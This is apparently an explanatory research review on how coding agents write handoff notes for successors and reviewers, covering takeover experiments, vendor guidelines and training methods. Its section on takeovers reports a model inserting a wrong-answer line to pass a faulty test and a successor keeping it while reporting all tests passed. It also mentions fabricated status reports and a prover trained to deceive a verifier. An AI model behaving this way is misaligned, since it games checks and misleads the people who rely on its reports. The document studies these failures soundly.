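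|---|---|
| State of the changes in the repository | Understanding of the problem |
| Source files changed | Work completed |
| Other files left behind | Evidence observed |
| Result of checks since the last change | Failures and error messages |
| Last check command the predecessor ran | Remaining uncertainty |
| Evidence from that check | What may need undoing |
| Whether the work still needs completing | Recommended next action |

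The successors were Qwen itself, Gemma 4 31B and Devstral Small 2 24B. Each took over at all 181 handoff points, once with each of four views, for a total of 2,172 runs. All three were told to treat the handoff material as historical notes and to check important claims against the repository.

KC and Budathoki measured effort by counting agent events (each action by the model and each result from a tool) and by totaling the prompt tokens the model processed during the run.

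### What the successors saved

| Successor and view | Tasks solved | Median events | Median prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, repository only | 46.4% | 99 | 1.63 million |
| Qwen, raw trace | 52.5% | 41 | 811,000 |
| Qwen, summary notes | 51.4% | 53 | 602,000 |
| Qwen, structured notes | 50.8% | 55 | 660,000 |
| Gemma, repository only | 42.5% | 49 | 738,000 |
| Gemma, raw trace | 49.2% | 21 | 300,000 |
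| Gemma, summary notes | 44.2% | 33 | 319,000 |
| Gemma, structured notes | 43.6% | 39 | 317,000 |
| Devstral, repository only | 34.3% | 175 | 3.94 million |
| Devstral, raw trace | 49.2% | 73 | 1.66 million |
| Devstral, summary notes | 43.6% | 123 | 2.30 million |
| Devstral, structured notes | 44.8% | 125 | 2.30 million |

Any account of the earlier work saved effort for all three successors. The raw trace cut median events by 57–59% and notes cut them by 20–46%, while prompt tokens fell by 42–63%. In a larger version with 6,120 takeovers, all three models also served as predecessors, and the raw trace reduced events in all nine pairings of predecessor and successor.

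The effect on solving the task was smaller. The raw trace raised the success rate by 6 to 15 percentage points. With notes, only Devstral's gains, of 9.4 and 10.5 points, were statistically significant. KC and Budathoki made nine such comparisons without correcting for their number. After a standard correction, only Devstral's gains would remain significant, so the raw trace's benefit to Qwen and Gemma is less certain.

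Much of Devstral's gain came from leaving finished work alone. At 61 of the handoff points, the predecessor had already fixed the problem before the interruption. Devstral broke 14 of these fixes when it had only the repository, but just one when it had summary notes. Avoiding this damage accounts for 13 of the 17 additional tasks it solved with summary notes, and 10 of the 19 it solved with structured notes. A newcomer evidently needs to know what already works as well as what to do next.

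### Why the full trace did best

The raw trace did best even though it gave the successor far more to read at the start. Its median first prompt was 87,000 characters, compared with about 10,000 for either kind of note and 7,200 for the repository alone. But the harness resends the history with every query, so the number of queries matters more than the length of the first prompt.

A rough calculation for Qwen illustrates this. At four characters per token, the trace adds about 20,000 tokens to each prompt. Qwen made about 20 queries after receiving it, so resending the trace took about 400,000 tokens, half of Qwen's total. Without the trace, Qwen made about 50 queries, built up a long history, and used 1.63 million tokens. Qwen used even fewer tokens with notes than with the trace, because the shorter prompt saved more tokens than the few extra queries added.

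The trace also keeps details that a summary may drop. In one task from the documentation tool Sphinx, only the successor with the trace succeeded. In another, only the successor with the structured notes succeeded, because they identified the bug, the relevant test and the doubtful part of the predecessor's fix. In a third task, from the testing tool pytest, the structured notes did not make clear whether the checks had passed. The successor with those notes failed, while those with the trace or the prose summary succeeded.

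A full trace contains the events behind any labels the predecessor coined. But it is practical only for short sessions, because the log of a four-day job could be too long for the context window.

### Failed tests and unhelpful notes

Successors needed the most effort when the interruption came after a failed check. With only the repository, the median was 122 events for Qwen, 63 for Gemma and 191 for Devstral. When the interruption came at the first check result, the medians were 93, 43 and 171.

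The likely reason is that a failed test usually leaves nothing in the files. The successor can see that a line has changed, but not which test failed or that the change was an attempt to fix it. Tuesday's diagnosis in the constructed note is also missing from the repository. Some of the difference may also be because the 31 runs with a failed check had harder tasks.

Notes didn't always help. At the 110 handoff points where the work was unfinished, Gemma completed 17.3% of the tasks with the repository alone, 15.5% with summary notes and 16.4% with structured notes. These differences of two tasks and one task could easily be chance. However, when KC and Budathoki read individual runs, they found two ways notes can do harm. Some notes omitted an exact command or warning that the next step depended on, and some successors trusted the predecessor's interpretation instead of rechecking it.

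### What the experiment didn't test

The successors were small models, with 24 to 31 billion parameters. The sessions were also short, with a median of 107 events in Qwen's uninterrupted runs. A stronger successor might rediscover the missing information faster, and a longer job would leave more to rediscover. No people took part, so the savings may not apply to a colleague reading the same notes.

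The notes were also better suited to a newcomer than most working notes, because a model wrote them for the handoff with access to the predecessor's whole log. An agent in a long session writes its notes piecemeal, sometimes after compaction has removed the details from its context.

Most importantly for the question of shorthand, KC and Budathoki didn't vary the wording of the notes. A predecessor interrupted at its first edit has had little time to coin labels, and the researchers didn't count any it used. Their results therefore measure the benefit of having any notes, and how much harm unclear notes do remains unknown.

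### When the predecessor is weaker or wrong

More history isn't always better, especially when the two agents differ in ability. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) switched between a cheaper, weaker model and a more capable one partway through SWE-bench Verified tasks. They always gave the successor the edited files but varied how much of the history it got. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

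| Predecessor and successor | Full trace | Summary by predecessor | Summary by successor | No history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.7 (stronger) | 69.2 | 71.8 | 69.6 | 72.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna to Sol (stronger) | 67.5 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 79.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 to Haiku 4.5 (weaker) | 65.6 | 66.8 | 63.7 | 60.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to Luna (weaker) | 81.0 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 75.4 |

The stronger successors did best with no history, and the weaker ones did worst without it. A stronger model may follow a weaker one's wrong turns if it can see them. In the Claude pair, discarding Haiku's work and letting Opus start again would have been more successful than continuing from the full trace, and would have cost $0.90 per task, including the abandoned work, instead of $1.61.

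Weaker successors without the history took 1.6 to 2 times as many steps after the handoff as those with the predecessor's summary, which matches the extra rediscovery work reported in *Handoff Debt*. Another point of agreement between the two studies is that Devstral, which solved the fewest tasks with the repository alone, gained the most from Qwen's trace.

Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025) reports a similar pattern with older models. Letta took runs in which a weak model had failed and had other models take over. These models did best when given only the files and machine state left by the failed run. They did worse when also given a summary of the earlier actions, and worst when given the full list of actions.

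A successor can also search the history instead of reading all of it. In *AgentBaton* (2026), Li, Jiang and colleagues compared putting the history in the successor's context with leaving it in a searchable log file. When a small model handed over to a stronger one, the log file gave better results in 10 of 12 comparisons and worse results in one. When a stronger model handed over to a small one, successors usually did better with the history in context if the predecessor was GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3, but the results were mixed for GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers suggest that this is because Sol doesn't expose its full reasoning, so its history contains less for the successor to use.

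Without any notes, a successor may also miss that its predecessor's work is incomplete. In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 198 cases in which an agent had declared a task finished although hidden tests still failed. They gave five newer models the original request and the files or machine the earlier agent had left, without telling them that the attempt had failed. On long software tasks, these models succeeded 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points less often than when they started from scratch.

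The inherited work on those software tasks was usually nearly correct, passing a median of 98.4% of the hidden tests. But in most failed continuations, exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the beginning, even though the successors could pass most of these tests when they started from scratch. Li, Liu and colleagues call this acceptance bias, because the successor treats the existing work as the definition of the task instead of checking it against the request. A note about remaining uncertainty might counter this bias, but their experiment didn't include one.

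Successors sometimes mishandle a takeover even when they have the full record. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) reports takeovers in which a weaker model had already cheated or written a false record. Leading models handled 81% of them correctly, compared with 97% when they started the same tasks themselves. In one case, Kimi K3 had added a line that returned a wrong answer so that the code would pass a faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 recognised that the test was wrong but kept the line and reported that all tests passed. GPT-6 Astra deleted the line and left the faulty test failing. A clearer note might not have changed what Claude Opus 5.5 did, since it had already recognised the problem.

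### Prose, fixed fields and recent messages

In *Handoff Debt*, prose summaries and structured notes performed about equally well, but Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026) found that structure helped in *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*. They compared three compact accounts of equal length: the most recent messages, a prose summary, and a structured state listing facts, commitments, past actions and remaining work. GPT-5.4 met every requirement on 52.1% of the continuation tasks with the structured state, 44.7% with recent messages and 42.8% with the prose summary. With the full history, it did so on 57.9%.

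The structured state also beat recent messages for the other five models. But when the scoring also checked whether the model had recorded an order's status correctly, the structured state did worse than recent messages for all five, although most of these differences could be due to chance. The tasks were mostly simulated conversations and customer orders. In the tasks about unfinished code, the successor wrote a progress report and didn't edit any files.

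The researchers had also selected tasks that required information from earlier in the session, which puts recent messages at a disadvantage. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that recent messages can help more than a summary when an agent needs to know exactly how far it has got. In its test, agents had completed a task in a set of simulated apps and only had to stop. Under the tightest length limit, agents with recent messages stopped in 77% of samples, compared with 45% for those with a summary.

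In another test, Min and colleagues restarted agents from the same point with either the recent history or a summary of it. The agents given summaries took more actions that were blocked or failed, and they repeated earlier actions more often. Lost information can't fully explain this, because the agents could have looked up the missing facts again in the apps. A summary may be accurate and still leave the reader unsure which step comes next.

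How much a successor needs a summary also depends on what it can recover from the files. In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had twelve models compress the history of partly completed tasks to about a tenth of its length. The same agent then continued from each summary. It had solved each task in all three earlier attempts. After compaction, it succeeded in 56.7% of cases on average, and in 68.5% with the best summariser, Claude Opus 5.

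For coding tasks, they also tested the agent with no summary at all:

| Progress when the history was replaced | Success with no summary | Average success with a summary |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 66.7% | 64.0% |
| 50% | 58.1% | 72.7% |
| 75% | 71.9% | 86.1% |

A summary gave no benefit a quarter of the way through the task, probably because the files already contained nearly everything there was to know. Later it added about 14 percentage points. Summaries of web research became less adequate as the work went on, because the evidence was in the history and not in any file.

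Chen and colleagues also found that when a summary left out something critical, the successor was more likely to repeat completed work. When the summary presented a tentative conclusion as settled, the successor was more likely to stop early with the task unsolved. These are only associations among failed runs. The second kind of error seems worse for a reviewer because an agent that stops early may appear to have finished, while repeated work shows up in the log.

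The experiment also gave successors no more steps than the original agent had needed to finish. Successors could therefore fail because they used up steps rediscovering what the original agent had already learned. In *Handoff Debt*, where successors had up to 500 steps, this rediscovery would only have taken extra effort.

### Repeated handoffs and wording

A job lasting several days may pass from one agent to another many times. According to *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), most of the information loss in a chain of handoffs comes from writing each note from the one before. An agent may leave out an observation because it doesn't yet know the observation matters. For example, an unexplained delay on Monday might make sense only next to a similar one on Wednesday. If Monday's note omits the delay, Wednesday's agent can't connect the two unless it goes back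 to the original log.

Some information is in neither the files nor the agent's own reasoning. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) describes a repository with two interchangeable login modules. The team had approved only one, and nothing in the code indicated which. Agents in a new session always chose the wrong module unless they had a record of the decision, in which case they always chose the right one. This was true of both a leading model and a small one. The test was tiny, but it resembles the instruction about Dana in the constructed note, because searching the repository would not reveal what she had decided.

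The wording of such an instruction matters too. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) tested what happens when a handoff rephrases a restriction that should stop the next agent. There were no failures in 120 runs when the agent received the restriction directly. When the handoff put a deadline first, so that the agent could read the restriction as a change to ongoing work, there were failures in 34% of runs.

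Of these experiments, that one comes closest to testing how notes should be written, but it concerns the strength of an instruction, and a reader can still understand a weakened instruction. None of the experiments measured how much shorthand hinders successors, which would require giving them the same facts in two versions, one with every label defined and one with the labels unexplained.

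## What notes should be required to contain

Developers have had to write rules for working notes without an experiment on wording to guide them. OpenAI and Anthropic publish instructions on what a coding agent should leave for people and agents who join later, and other developers copy and adapt these instructions. The two companies differ mainly on when the agent has to be clear, and this difference matters most to a reviewer who arrives mid-task.

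### The rules now in use

OpenAI's strictest rules apply to the ExecPlan, or execution plan, a file that a coding agent writes before a large job and revises as it works. Aaron Friel of OpenAI described the method at the company's 2025 developer conference and published a template, PLANS.md, that October (friel-openai, 2025). Other developers have since adapted it. One copy, *Execution Plans (ExecPlans)*, requires the agent to treat the reader as a complete beginner to the repository who has only the current files and the plan. The Agent Skills version, *Codex execution plans (ExecPlans)*, requires every revision to remain self-contained and the agent to define each technical term immediately or avoid it.

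In *Plans.md file mentioned in the Shipping with Codex talk at Dev Day*, members of OpenAI's developer forum reconstructed the template from a recording of the talk. The earlier sections come from the recording, but the members had Google's Gemini write the last four. Under the template, the agent keeps a checklist with the time of each completed step, and splits any half-finished task into what is done and what remains. It logs every decision with the reason, the date and who made it, and gives evidence for anything surprising it finds. It describes the current state "as if the reader knows nothing", with full paths for the important files and no references to earlier plans.

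*The ExecPlan Pattern* (2026) reports that developers have used the template for seven-hour sessions, and a four-file variant for a 25-hour session that produced about 30,000 lines of code. These figures show that an agent with a plan can work for a long time, but they include no comparison run without a plan and don't show whether a newcomer could have followed the file in the sixth hour.

Shorthand can appear even under these rules. A sample prompt in OpenAI's *Modernizing your Codebase with Codex* (2025) asks the agent to keep the plan readable for someone new to the repository, but it refers to "MTR sections" without explaining that MTR stands for modernization technical report. The sample plan that follows gives the full name next to the abbreviation, so a newcomer can work it out.

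Anthropic's main requirement applies to the agent's final message. In its guide to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic suggests telling the model that terse shorthand is fine between tool calls, where it is thinking out loud, but that the final message is for a reader who saw none of that. The model should open with the outcome, then explain the one or two things it needs from the user as if they were new. It should avoid terms it used while working unless it reintroduces them, and add a plain-language clause about each file or commit it mentions. If it has to choose between short and clear, it should choose clear. Anthropic offers this as text for developers to add to their own instructions, so it has no effect unless they add it.

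Anthropic's designs for long runs also rely on written records, such as the feature list, progress file and commits described earlier. In a later design, one agent wrote the code and another tested it, and before each stage they agreed in files on what would count as finished. They listed 27 criteria for one stage, which a reviewer arriving partway through could have used to tell unfinished work from faulty work. Anthropic later dropped the stages because a newer model could stay on course without them. But it was testing which parts of the design the model still needed, and a part the model no longer needs may still help a newcomer.

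Both companies also publish general statements of how their models should behave, but these are less specific about working notes than the guides and templates are. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic asks the model to be truthful, to show no more confidence than the evidence supports, to have no hidden agenda and to volunteer information the user would want. A note can meet the first three standards and still call a script "K". In the January edition, Anthropic said it expected to give more detailed guidance on long autonomous tasks later, and it listed agentic workflows among the subjects that separate guidelines might cover. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI describes its counterpart, the Model Spec, as its formal framework for model behaviour.

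| Instructions | Text that must be clear | Intended reader | When it must be clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExecPlan template | The plan file | A complete beginner to the repository | At every revision |
| Fable 5 guide | The final message | A user who saw none of the work | When the agent ends its turn |
| Anthropic's design with restarts | Feature list, progress file and commits | The next agent | When a session ends |

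### A reviewer who arrives on Thursday

Suppose the payment job in the constructed example runs from Monday to Friday, and a colleague checks on it on Thursday afternoon. If the agent follows only Anthropic's suggested text, it hasn't yet had to explain its vocabulary, so she has the messages between steps, where shorthand is allowed, and files that may repeat the same labels. If the agent keeps an ExecPlan, she should find a document she can read from top to bottom, though it may be a few hours out of date.

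Anthropic's text does help some people who join mid-task. Anthropic also suggests that the model stop before a destructive or irreversible action, when the scope of the job really changes, or when it needs something only the user can provide. The model should then ask its question and end the turn, so the instructions for final messages apply. Those instructions don't help someone who arrives unprompted, perhaps because the job is taking too long or costing too much.

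Some sessions never reach a final message, for example because the user interrupts or the machine crashes. Even if the agent finishes on Friday, compaction may already have removed the definitions it needs for its final message.

Developers can narrow the gap with what Anthropic calls a send-to-user tool, which displays a message word for word while the agent keeps working. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 rarely uses the tool unless the developer tells it when to. The tool delivers the message to the user, so a colleague who joins later still has to find it.

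The two sets of instructions are compatible. An agent could write "B2 red again" between steps and still leave B2 out of its plan. Keeping the two vocabularies apart is difficult, though, because models tend to reuse wording already in their context. An ExecPlan also covers only the plan, so commit messages and code comments, which may outlast it, need their own rules.

### What each duty fixes and costs

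**Definitions.** The simplest approach is to avoid coining labels. The agent could refer to K by the script's filename, which a newcomer can search for. The US government's *Plain Language Guide Series* advises writers never to give an ordinary word a special meaning, which would rule out "the shim".

If a label is worth having, the agent can define it where it appears or in a glossary. The US guide favours defining it where it appears and warns against long sections of definitions. The State of Georgia's *EXAMPLE*, a set of model requirements for plain language, also has writers define acronyms at first use. A mid-task reviewer may open only the latest entry in a progress file, so the agent must define each label at its first use in every entry, though regular readers will find the repetition slightly tedious.

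A glossary avoids the repetition, but someone has to maintain it, and it doesn't help readers who don't realise they have misunderstood a word. It is most useful for official codes that appear in many files. In *Plan documents*, for example, a developer labels parallel strands of work WS1 or WS-P1.1. These codes make scheduling easier, but a newcomer can't guess what any of them covers.

Notes should include a **dated state summary** that tells a newcomer where to start. Two good tests from Georgia's checklist are whether a first-time reader can tell what changed and whether they can tell what they need to do. Without a date, an old summary looks just like a current one. If the summary also names the latest commit at the time of writing, a reviewer can see which commits have landed since and check those first. The main drawback is that the agent has to revise the summary throughout the job.

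**Reasons for decisions.** Reasons are the hardest thing to recover later because the files often don't contain them, as with the two login modules. Some reasons aren't available to the agent either. In OpenAI's modernization guide, engineers fill in what Codex can't infer from the code, such as who owns a system and what level of service the company has promised.

Reasons also affect how a successor treats an instruction. Anthropic wants Claude to regard instructions in documents and tool results as information rather than as commands it must obey, and a progress file that Claude opens seems to be such a document. A successor that reads "leave K alone" can't judge how serious the risk is unless it knows that customers' orders depend on the old keys.

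Logging every decision, as the ExecPlan template requires, could bury that warning among hundreds of trivial choices. A narrower rule would cover only decisions that a newcomer might reasonably reverse and couldn't work out from the files. The entry should also record who decided, because a successor should respond differently to "Dana has ruled this out" than to "I thought this looked risky."

**Evidence for claims.** Anthropic reports, without giving figures, that its instruction to check progress claims against tool results nearly eliminated fabricated status reports in its tests of Fable 5, even on tasks designed to provoke them. The check uses results from the agent's session, which a newcomer may not have, so the note also needs to include a pointer to them. A command the reader can rerun or the number of a test run is usually enough, without pages of pasted output.

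**Notes should include a handoff note at each stopping point** to help the successor if a session ends early. An agent can't always tell when it is about to stop, so it has to write the note at each milestone and replace it at the next. Old handoff notes can pile up, which the developer in *Plan documents* avoids by keeping decisions, plans and handoffs separate. Each handoff lists what has to happen the next morning and the commands to check it, and its contents move into the plan once someone has dealt with them.

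### The constructed note, rewritten

The original note was "B2 still red after the shim revert. Same cause as Tuesday. Leave K alone until Dana's call." Under these duties, the agent might have written the following, which includes some further invented details.

> At 14:10 UTC on Thursday 12 March (commit `7c41e0a`), I am on day 4 of moving the shop's payments to the new supplier. `payments-test`, the automated build that runs the payment tests, still fails (run 418, 13:52). It was already failing before this morning, when I removed the compatibility layer I wrote on Monday (`supplier_adapter.py`). The checkout now calls the new supplier directly, so nothing needs that layer. The build is probably loading an outdated copy of the settings file, which caused Tuesday's failure with the same error message, but I haven't confirmed this today. The next step is to compare the build's copy with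 `config/payments.yaml` and, if they match, look for another cause. Running `replace_keys.sh` would cancel access keys that some unfinished orders still need, and restarting the payment service runs the same script. Both must wait until Dana, who runs operations, decides it is safe. She will record her decision here, so nobody needs to contact her.

The new note needs no glossary because the labels are gone. The colleague can see that this morning's change didn't break the build, and the returning user knows that Dana isn't waiting for a call. The successor agent knows what to do next and which two actions to avoid.

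Having to give evidence changed the note's content as well as its wording. "Same cause as Tuesday" sounds like a finding, but the agent had only seen the same error message. When it had to point to evidence, it could no longer present the cause as settled. A successor that trusted the original note might have replaced the settings file and then not understood why the build failed again.

The rewritten note is about 160 words long, more than nine times the length of the original. That could be 250 tokens, or 5,000 if the agent rewrites it 20 times during the job. In the takeover experiment with Qwen, having notes instead of only the repository saved the successor about a million prompt tokens. The comparison is rough because output tokens usually cost more than input tokens, and that successor was working on other tasks. But even if the true saving were a fiftieth as large, the notes would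 probably save more than they cost the first time someone took over.

Besides adding words, this requires the agent to stop and work out what has changed since the last version. If it does this carelessly, the note will be clear but wrong.

### The case for asking less

The best argument against requiring a lot in notes is that they go stale. Lopopolo (2026) reports in *Harness engineering*, an account of software written entirely by Codex, that his team at OpenAI first put all its guidance in one large file. The file crowded out the task, people stopped maintaining it, and agents couldn't tell which rules were still true. The team replaced it with a map of about 100 lines that points to other documents.

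It also automated much of the upkeep. Software checks that the documents are current and correctly linked, and an agent regularly looks for descriptions that no longer match the code and proposes corrections. This works for documents about code because the agent can compare them with the code. Such an agent would not detect that Dana had changed her mind on the phone, because nothing in the repository would show it.

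Finished plans can go stale too. friel-openai was moving towards keeping them in the repository but hadn't decided whether this helped in the long term, because an old plan might confuse an agent. For memory files, Anthropic suggests that the model update existing notes instead of adding duplicates, delete any that turn out to be wrong, and not save what the repository already records. Following this advice would leave less to maintain.

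An outdated permission can do more harm than an outdated warning. If the warning about the key script stays in the file after Dana has lifted it, the job is delayed until someone asks her, but if the file still says the script is safe when it no longer is, customers' orders may fail. An agent short of time should therefore keep permissions up to date before anything else, or give them an expiry date.

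Some readers also prefer dense notes, as a few of Anthropic's staff did with Mythos Preview. OpenAI made Codex's Plan Mode concise by default. The developer who adapted the template in *Execution Plans (ExecPlans)* had to tell the agent to ignore instructions to use three to five short sections and name no more than three file paths. Longer notes aren't necessarily better, and Anthropic says that without guidance Fable 5 can write heavily structured pull request descriptions and comments that narrate the next line of code.

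Anthropic recommends keeping text short by leaving out details that wouldn't change what the reader does next, not by compressing the rest into fragments and abbreviations. This seems right for working notes too. A clause explaining what `replace_keys.sh` does takes an expert who already knows a second or two to read, but it may save a newcomer much more time.

A long template may also interfere with the work. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions developed for earlier models are often too prescriptive for Fable 5 and can make its output worse. The warning is about instructions in general and doesn't show that note templates do harm, but it is a reason to require six useful items instead of sixteen.

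What notes should contain also depends on who will read them. Lopopolo's team has moved almost all reviewing to other agents, and human review of pull requests is optional. The team accepts code that doesn't suit human tastes if it is correct, maintainable and legible to future agent runs. A project like that might reasonably drop requirements that help only people, though they would matter again if something went wrong and a person had to step in.

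### Could a model explain the log instead?

The most serious alternative to better notes is to let the agent write as it likes and have a model explain the session log to anyone who asks. The log contains far more than any summary. In one takeover experiment, successors given the raw trace finished in fewer steps than those given notes. An explanation written on request also addresses the reader's question, and nobody has to maintain it.

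People already work this way in conversation. In *Plainer language for better agent UX*, the developer onusoz (2026) describes "plainer language" as perhaps their most used prompt and recommends repeating it up to ten times until the answer makes sense. onusoz was complaining about long-winded answers, but the same request would work on terse ones. OpenAI's *Codex-maxxing for long-running work* suggests keeping important conversations going so that their history stays available, although this can cost more than starting afresh.

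An explainer can work only with what someone recorded. The log of the payment job may show that the agent decided not to run the key script, but if the agent gave its reason only in hidden reasoning text, the explainer won't find it. The explainer also won't find what Dana told the user on the phone. A model that can't find a reason may invent a plausible one. A reviewer who reads that the agent avoided the script "to reduce risk during the migration" couldn't tell that the explainer had made this up, or that unfinished orders were at stake.

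Reviewers also have to know what to ask. The developer in *Plainer language for better agent UX* could keep asking because they knew they hadn't understood. But a successor about to restart the payment service won't ask whether the restart affects customers' access keys, because nothing suggests the two are connected.

A team can partly solve this by writing the questions in advance. Whenever someone joins, the explainer could report what is unfinished, what the newcomer mustn't do, what people have decided and which claims nobody has checked. The newcomer would then learn about the key script without having to suspect a problem, as long as the warning was in the log. In effect, a model would write a state summary on demand, which would be more up to date than one in a file.

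Access can be a problem because the log is often on someone else's machine. If the log is too long for the explainer's context window, the explainer has to search it and may miss the relevant part. Each reviewer who asks also gets a new explanation, which may differ from the one a colleague received.

If the session log is complete and every reviewer can open it, explanations on request can replace many definitions and much of the routine history. They can't replace reasons, approvals and unspoken doubts, which the agent has to write down while it still has them. Warnings also have to be where people will see them before they act. A team with such a log could reasonably ask for a few lines on these and leave the rest to explanations on request. Most teams can't rely on the log, because notes in a repository often reach people who will never see the session.

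### Matching the duty to the risk

Current rules already make exceptions for small jobs. The version of OpenAI's *Codex Execution Plans (ExecPlans)* for one of the company's Python repositories requires an agent to write a plan for any task likely to take more than about an hour, but not for a trivial fix. If the agent skips the plan on a complex task, it must say why, so that reviewers understand the choice. Lopopolo's team uses short-lived, lightweight plans for small changes and keeps full plans in the repository for complex work. A template by walkinglabs requires a plan if a job spans more than one session, changes more than one subsystem, is risky to test or release, or depends on open decisions.

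A time threshold is easy to apply but misses some of the risk. Replacing the shop's access keys takes seconds, so a five-minute session that came close to doing it would need a better note than a day spent renaming variables. Session length is a sensible trigger for a state summary, but warnings should depend on what could go wrong.

| Text or situation | What to require |
|---|---|
| Messages between steps | Shorthand is fine, but its labels stay out of files unless the agent defines them there |
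| Small fix in one short session | A commit message that explains the change |
| Job of more than an hour, or more than one session | A dated state summary, revised at each milestone, with evidence and open questions |
| Decision that the files don't explain | The reason and who decided, however short the job |
| Action that could do serious or irreversible harm | A warning in full sentences that gives the reason, what it rules out and who can lift it |
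| Code comments and commit messages | Nothing that a reader could understand only by having followed the session |

The agent should put a warning both in the progress file and where someone would take the action. A successor might open `replace_keys.sh` without reading any notes, so the top of the script is a good place for it. It would be safer still for the script to refuse to run until Dana has approved it, since that works even if nobody reads the warning.

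Code comments need a strict rule because they outlast the task. A team can delete a progress file with little loss when the job is finished, but a comment that reads "same workaround as Tuesday" may still be in the code five years later, when even the person who set the task won't know which workaround it means.

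## Training agents to write for a newcomer

Instructions about notes may not override an agent's habits. Mythos Preview wrote that its default style kept coming back after it had fixed a passage on request. Training could change that default. How to train depends partly on where the shorthand comes from, and reference games played by models offer some clues.

### Models that didn't shorten, and models trained to

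In *Talk Less, Interact Better*, Hua and Artzi (2024) had five models play the director in a repeated reference game. Each model, with the whole game in its context, described four similar images six times so that GPT-4 could pick out the image being described. GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Claude 3 Opus wrote longer descriptions as the game went on and kept introducing new words. The two open models, IDEFICS and LLaVa, mostly repeated what they had already written. The three stronger models shortened their descriptions and settled on consistent wording, as people do, only when the prompt told them exactly how.

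This suggests that imitation only partly explains shorthand. A model that copies its own recent text will keep a long description as readily as a short one, which is what IDEFICS and LLaVa did. Imitation can spread a label that already exists, but something else has to produce it.

Newer models do invent their own shorthand. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Jiao, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) mentions that GPT-6 Astra plans in an algebraic shorthand it invented while playing the games in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. Changes in training since 2024 are the obvious possible cause, but the tasks also differ, since a long game is unlike 24 short descriptions.

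In *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025) searched 2,000 television scripts for places where characters mention something again in fewer words. They then trained two open models, Gemma and Llama, to prefer the full form for a first mention and the short form for a repeated one. After training, in a game of describing household objects without naming them, Gemma's messages became 26% shorter between the first round and the last, and Llama's became 14% shorter.

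In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to describe images concisely without using human examples. The model described an image in four ways, a second model guessed the image from each description, and training favoured the shortest description that led to a correct guess. When people did the guessing, the trained model's messages about photographs became 41% shorter over a game, while success rose by 16%. Training for success alone made messages 7% longer, and training for brevity alone made them so uninformative that a model guessed little better than chance.

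This supports the conjecture that pressure towards short output contributes to shorthand. However, the short messages were useful only when training also rewarded being understood by a listener who had seen the earlier rounds. In the rational speech act formula, that training uses the shared history as the context C, so the model learns to write for a partner who knows that history.

Neither paper's main results include a listener who had missed those rounds, so we don't know how the training affects an outsider's understanding. Researchers could easily test this by showing the last round's messages to new people. I expect outsiders would understand them fairly well with the four images in front of them and much worse without. In one game, the model settled on a description of a photograph that left out the kites because mentioning them didn't help distinguish two of the images, and that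 description works only for someone looking at the same set.

The television-script method could help newcomers if developers changed what counts as a first mention. Hua and colleagues included 10,135 examples of full first mentions so that the model wouldn't use a short form before anyone could understand it. If a coding agent defines a term only at its first mention in a session, a later entry in the progress file will just say "the shim". Developers could instead build training examples that define the term at its first mention in each day's entry, although there is no sign yet that anyone has.

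### A game between a prover and a verifier

Another approach is to include a reader in the training. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI with grade-school maths problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, judged whether they were correct. The researchers hoped that solutions a small model could check would also be easy for people to check.

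The prover had two roles, which it learned from different prompts. In the helpful role it had to write a correct solution that convinced the verifier. In the sneaky role it had to write a wrong solution that convinced the verifier. Training went in rounds:

1. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from the original prover and from the provers of earlier rounds.
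2. The prover practised both roles against this verifier, which scored how convincing each solution was.
3. Both models went back to their starting weights, the new solutions joined the verifier's examples, and the next round began.

In the version that worked best, the reward compared each solution's score with the average for the same problem and role. A solution at or below the average got −1. A solution above it got the difference if it suited the role, and minus the difference if it didn't, so a convincing correct answer got a positive reward in the helpful role and a negative one in the sneaky role.

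The sneaky role gives the verifier practice with errors designed to fool it. Without that practice, a prover could win by sounding right. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded the prover only for being convincing, human judges showed no significant improvement across rounds, though the pilot study had design flaws.

They also trained a prover only to get the right answer. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them. An agent's notes could therefore become harder to read by getting longer, as well as by getting terser.

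With the game, the contractors judged solutions more accurately and quickly from round to round. By the end, the helpful prover's solutions were as easy to judge as the untrained prover's, and far more of them were correct. The helpful prover still solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correctness, about 60% compared with 80%, according to a later paper. Researchers call this loss the legibility tax.

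The training also made the sneaky prover good at writing readable falsehoods. Its errors became subtler, and in the same flawed pilot the contractors caught fewer of them in later rounds. Anyone who trains agents to write notes this way will have to keep the sneaky version out of use.

The game worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. A verifier ten times smaller than that range made training unstable, and one as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that were hard to read. The researchers suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself.

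A newcomer reading working notes lacks information, whereas the verifier in this game sees the whole problem and solution and lacks only ability. To train agents to write notes for newcomers, developers would have to use a reader that cannot see the session, and decide separately how capable that reader should be.

### What followed in 2025 and 2026

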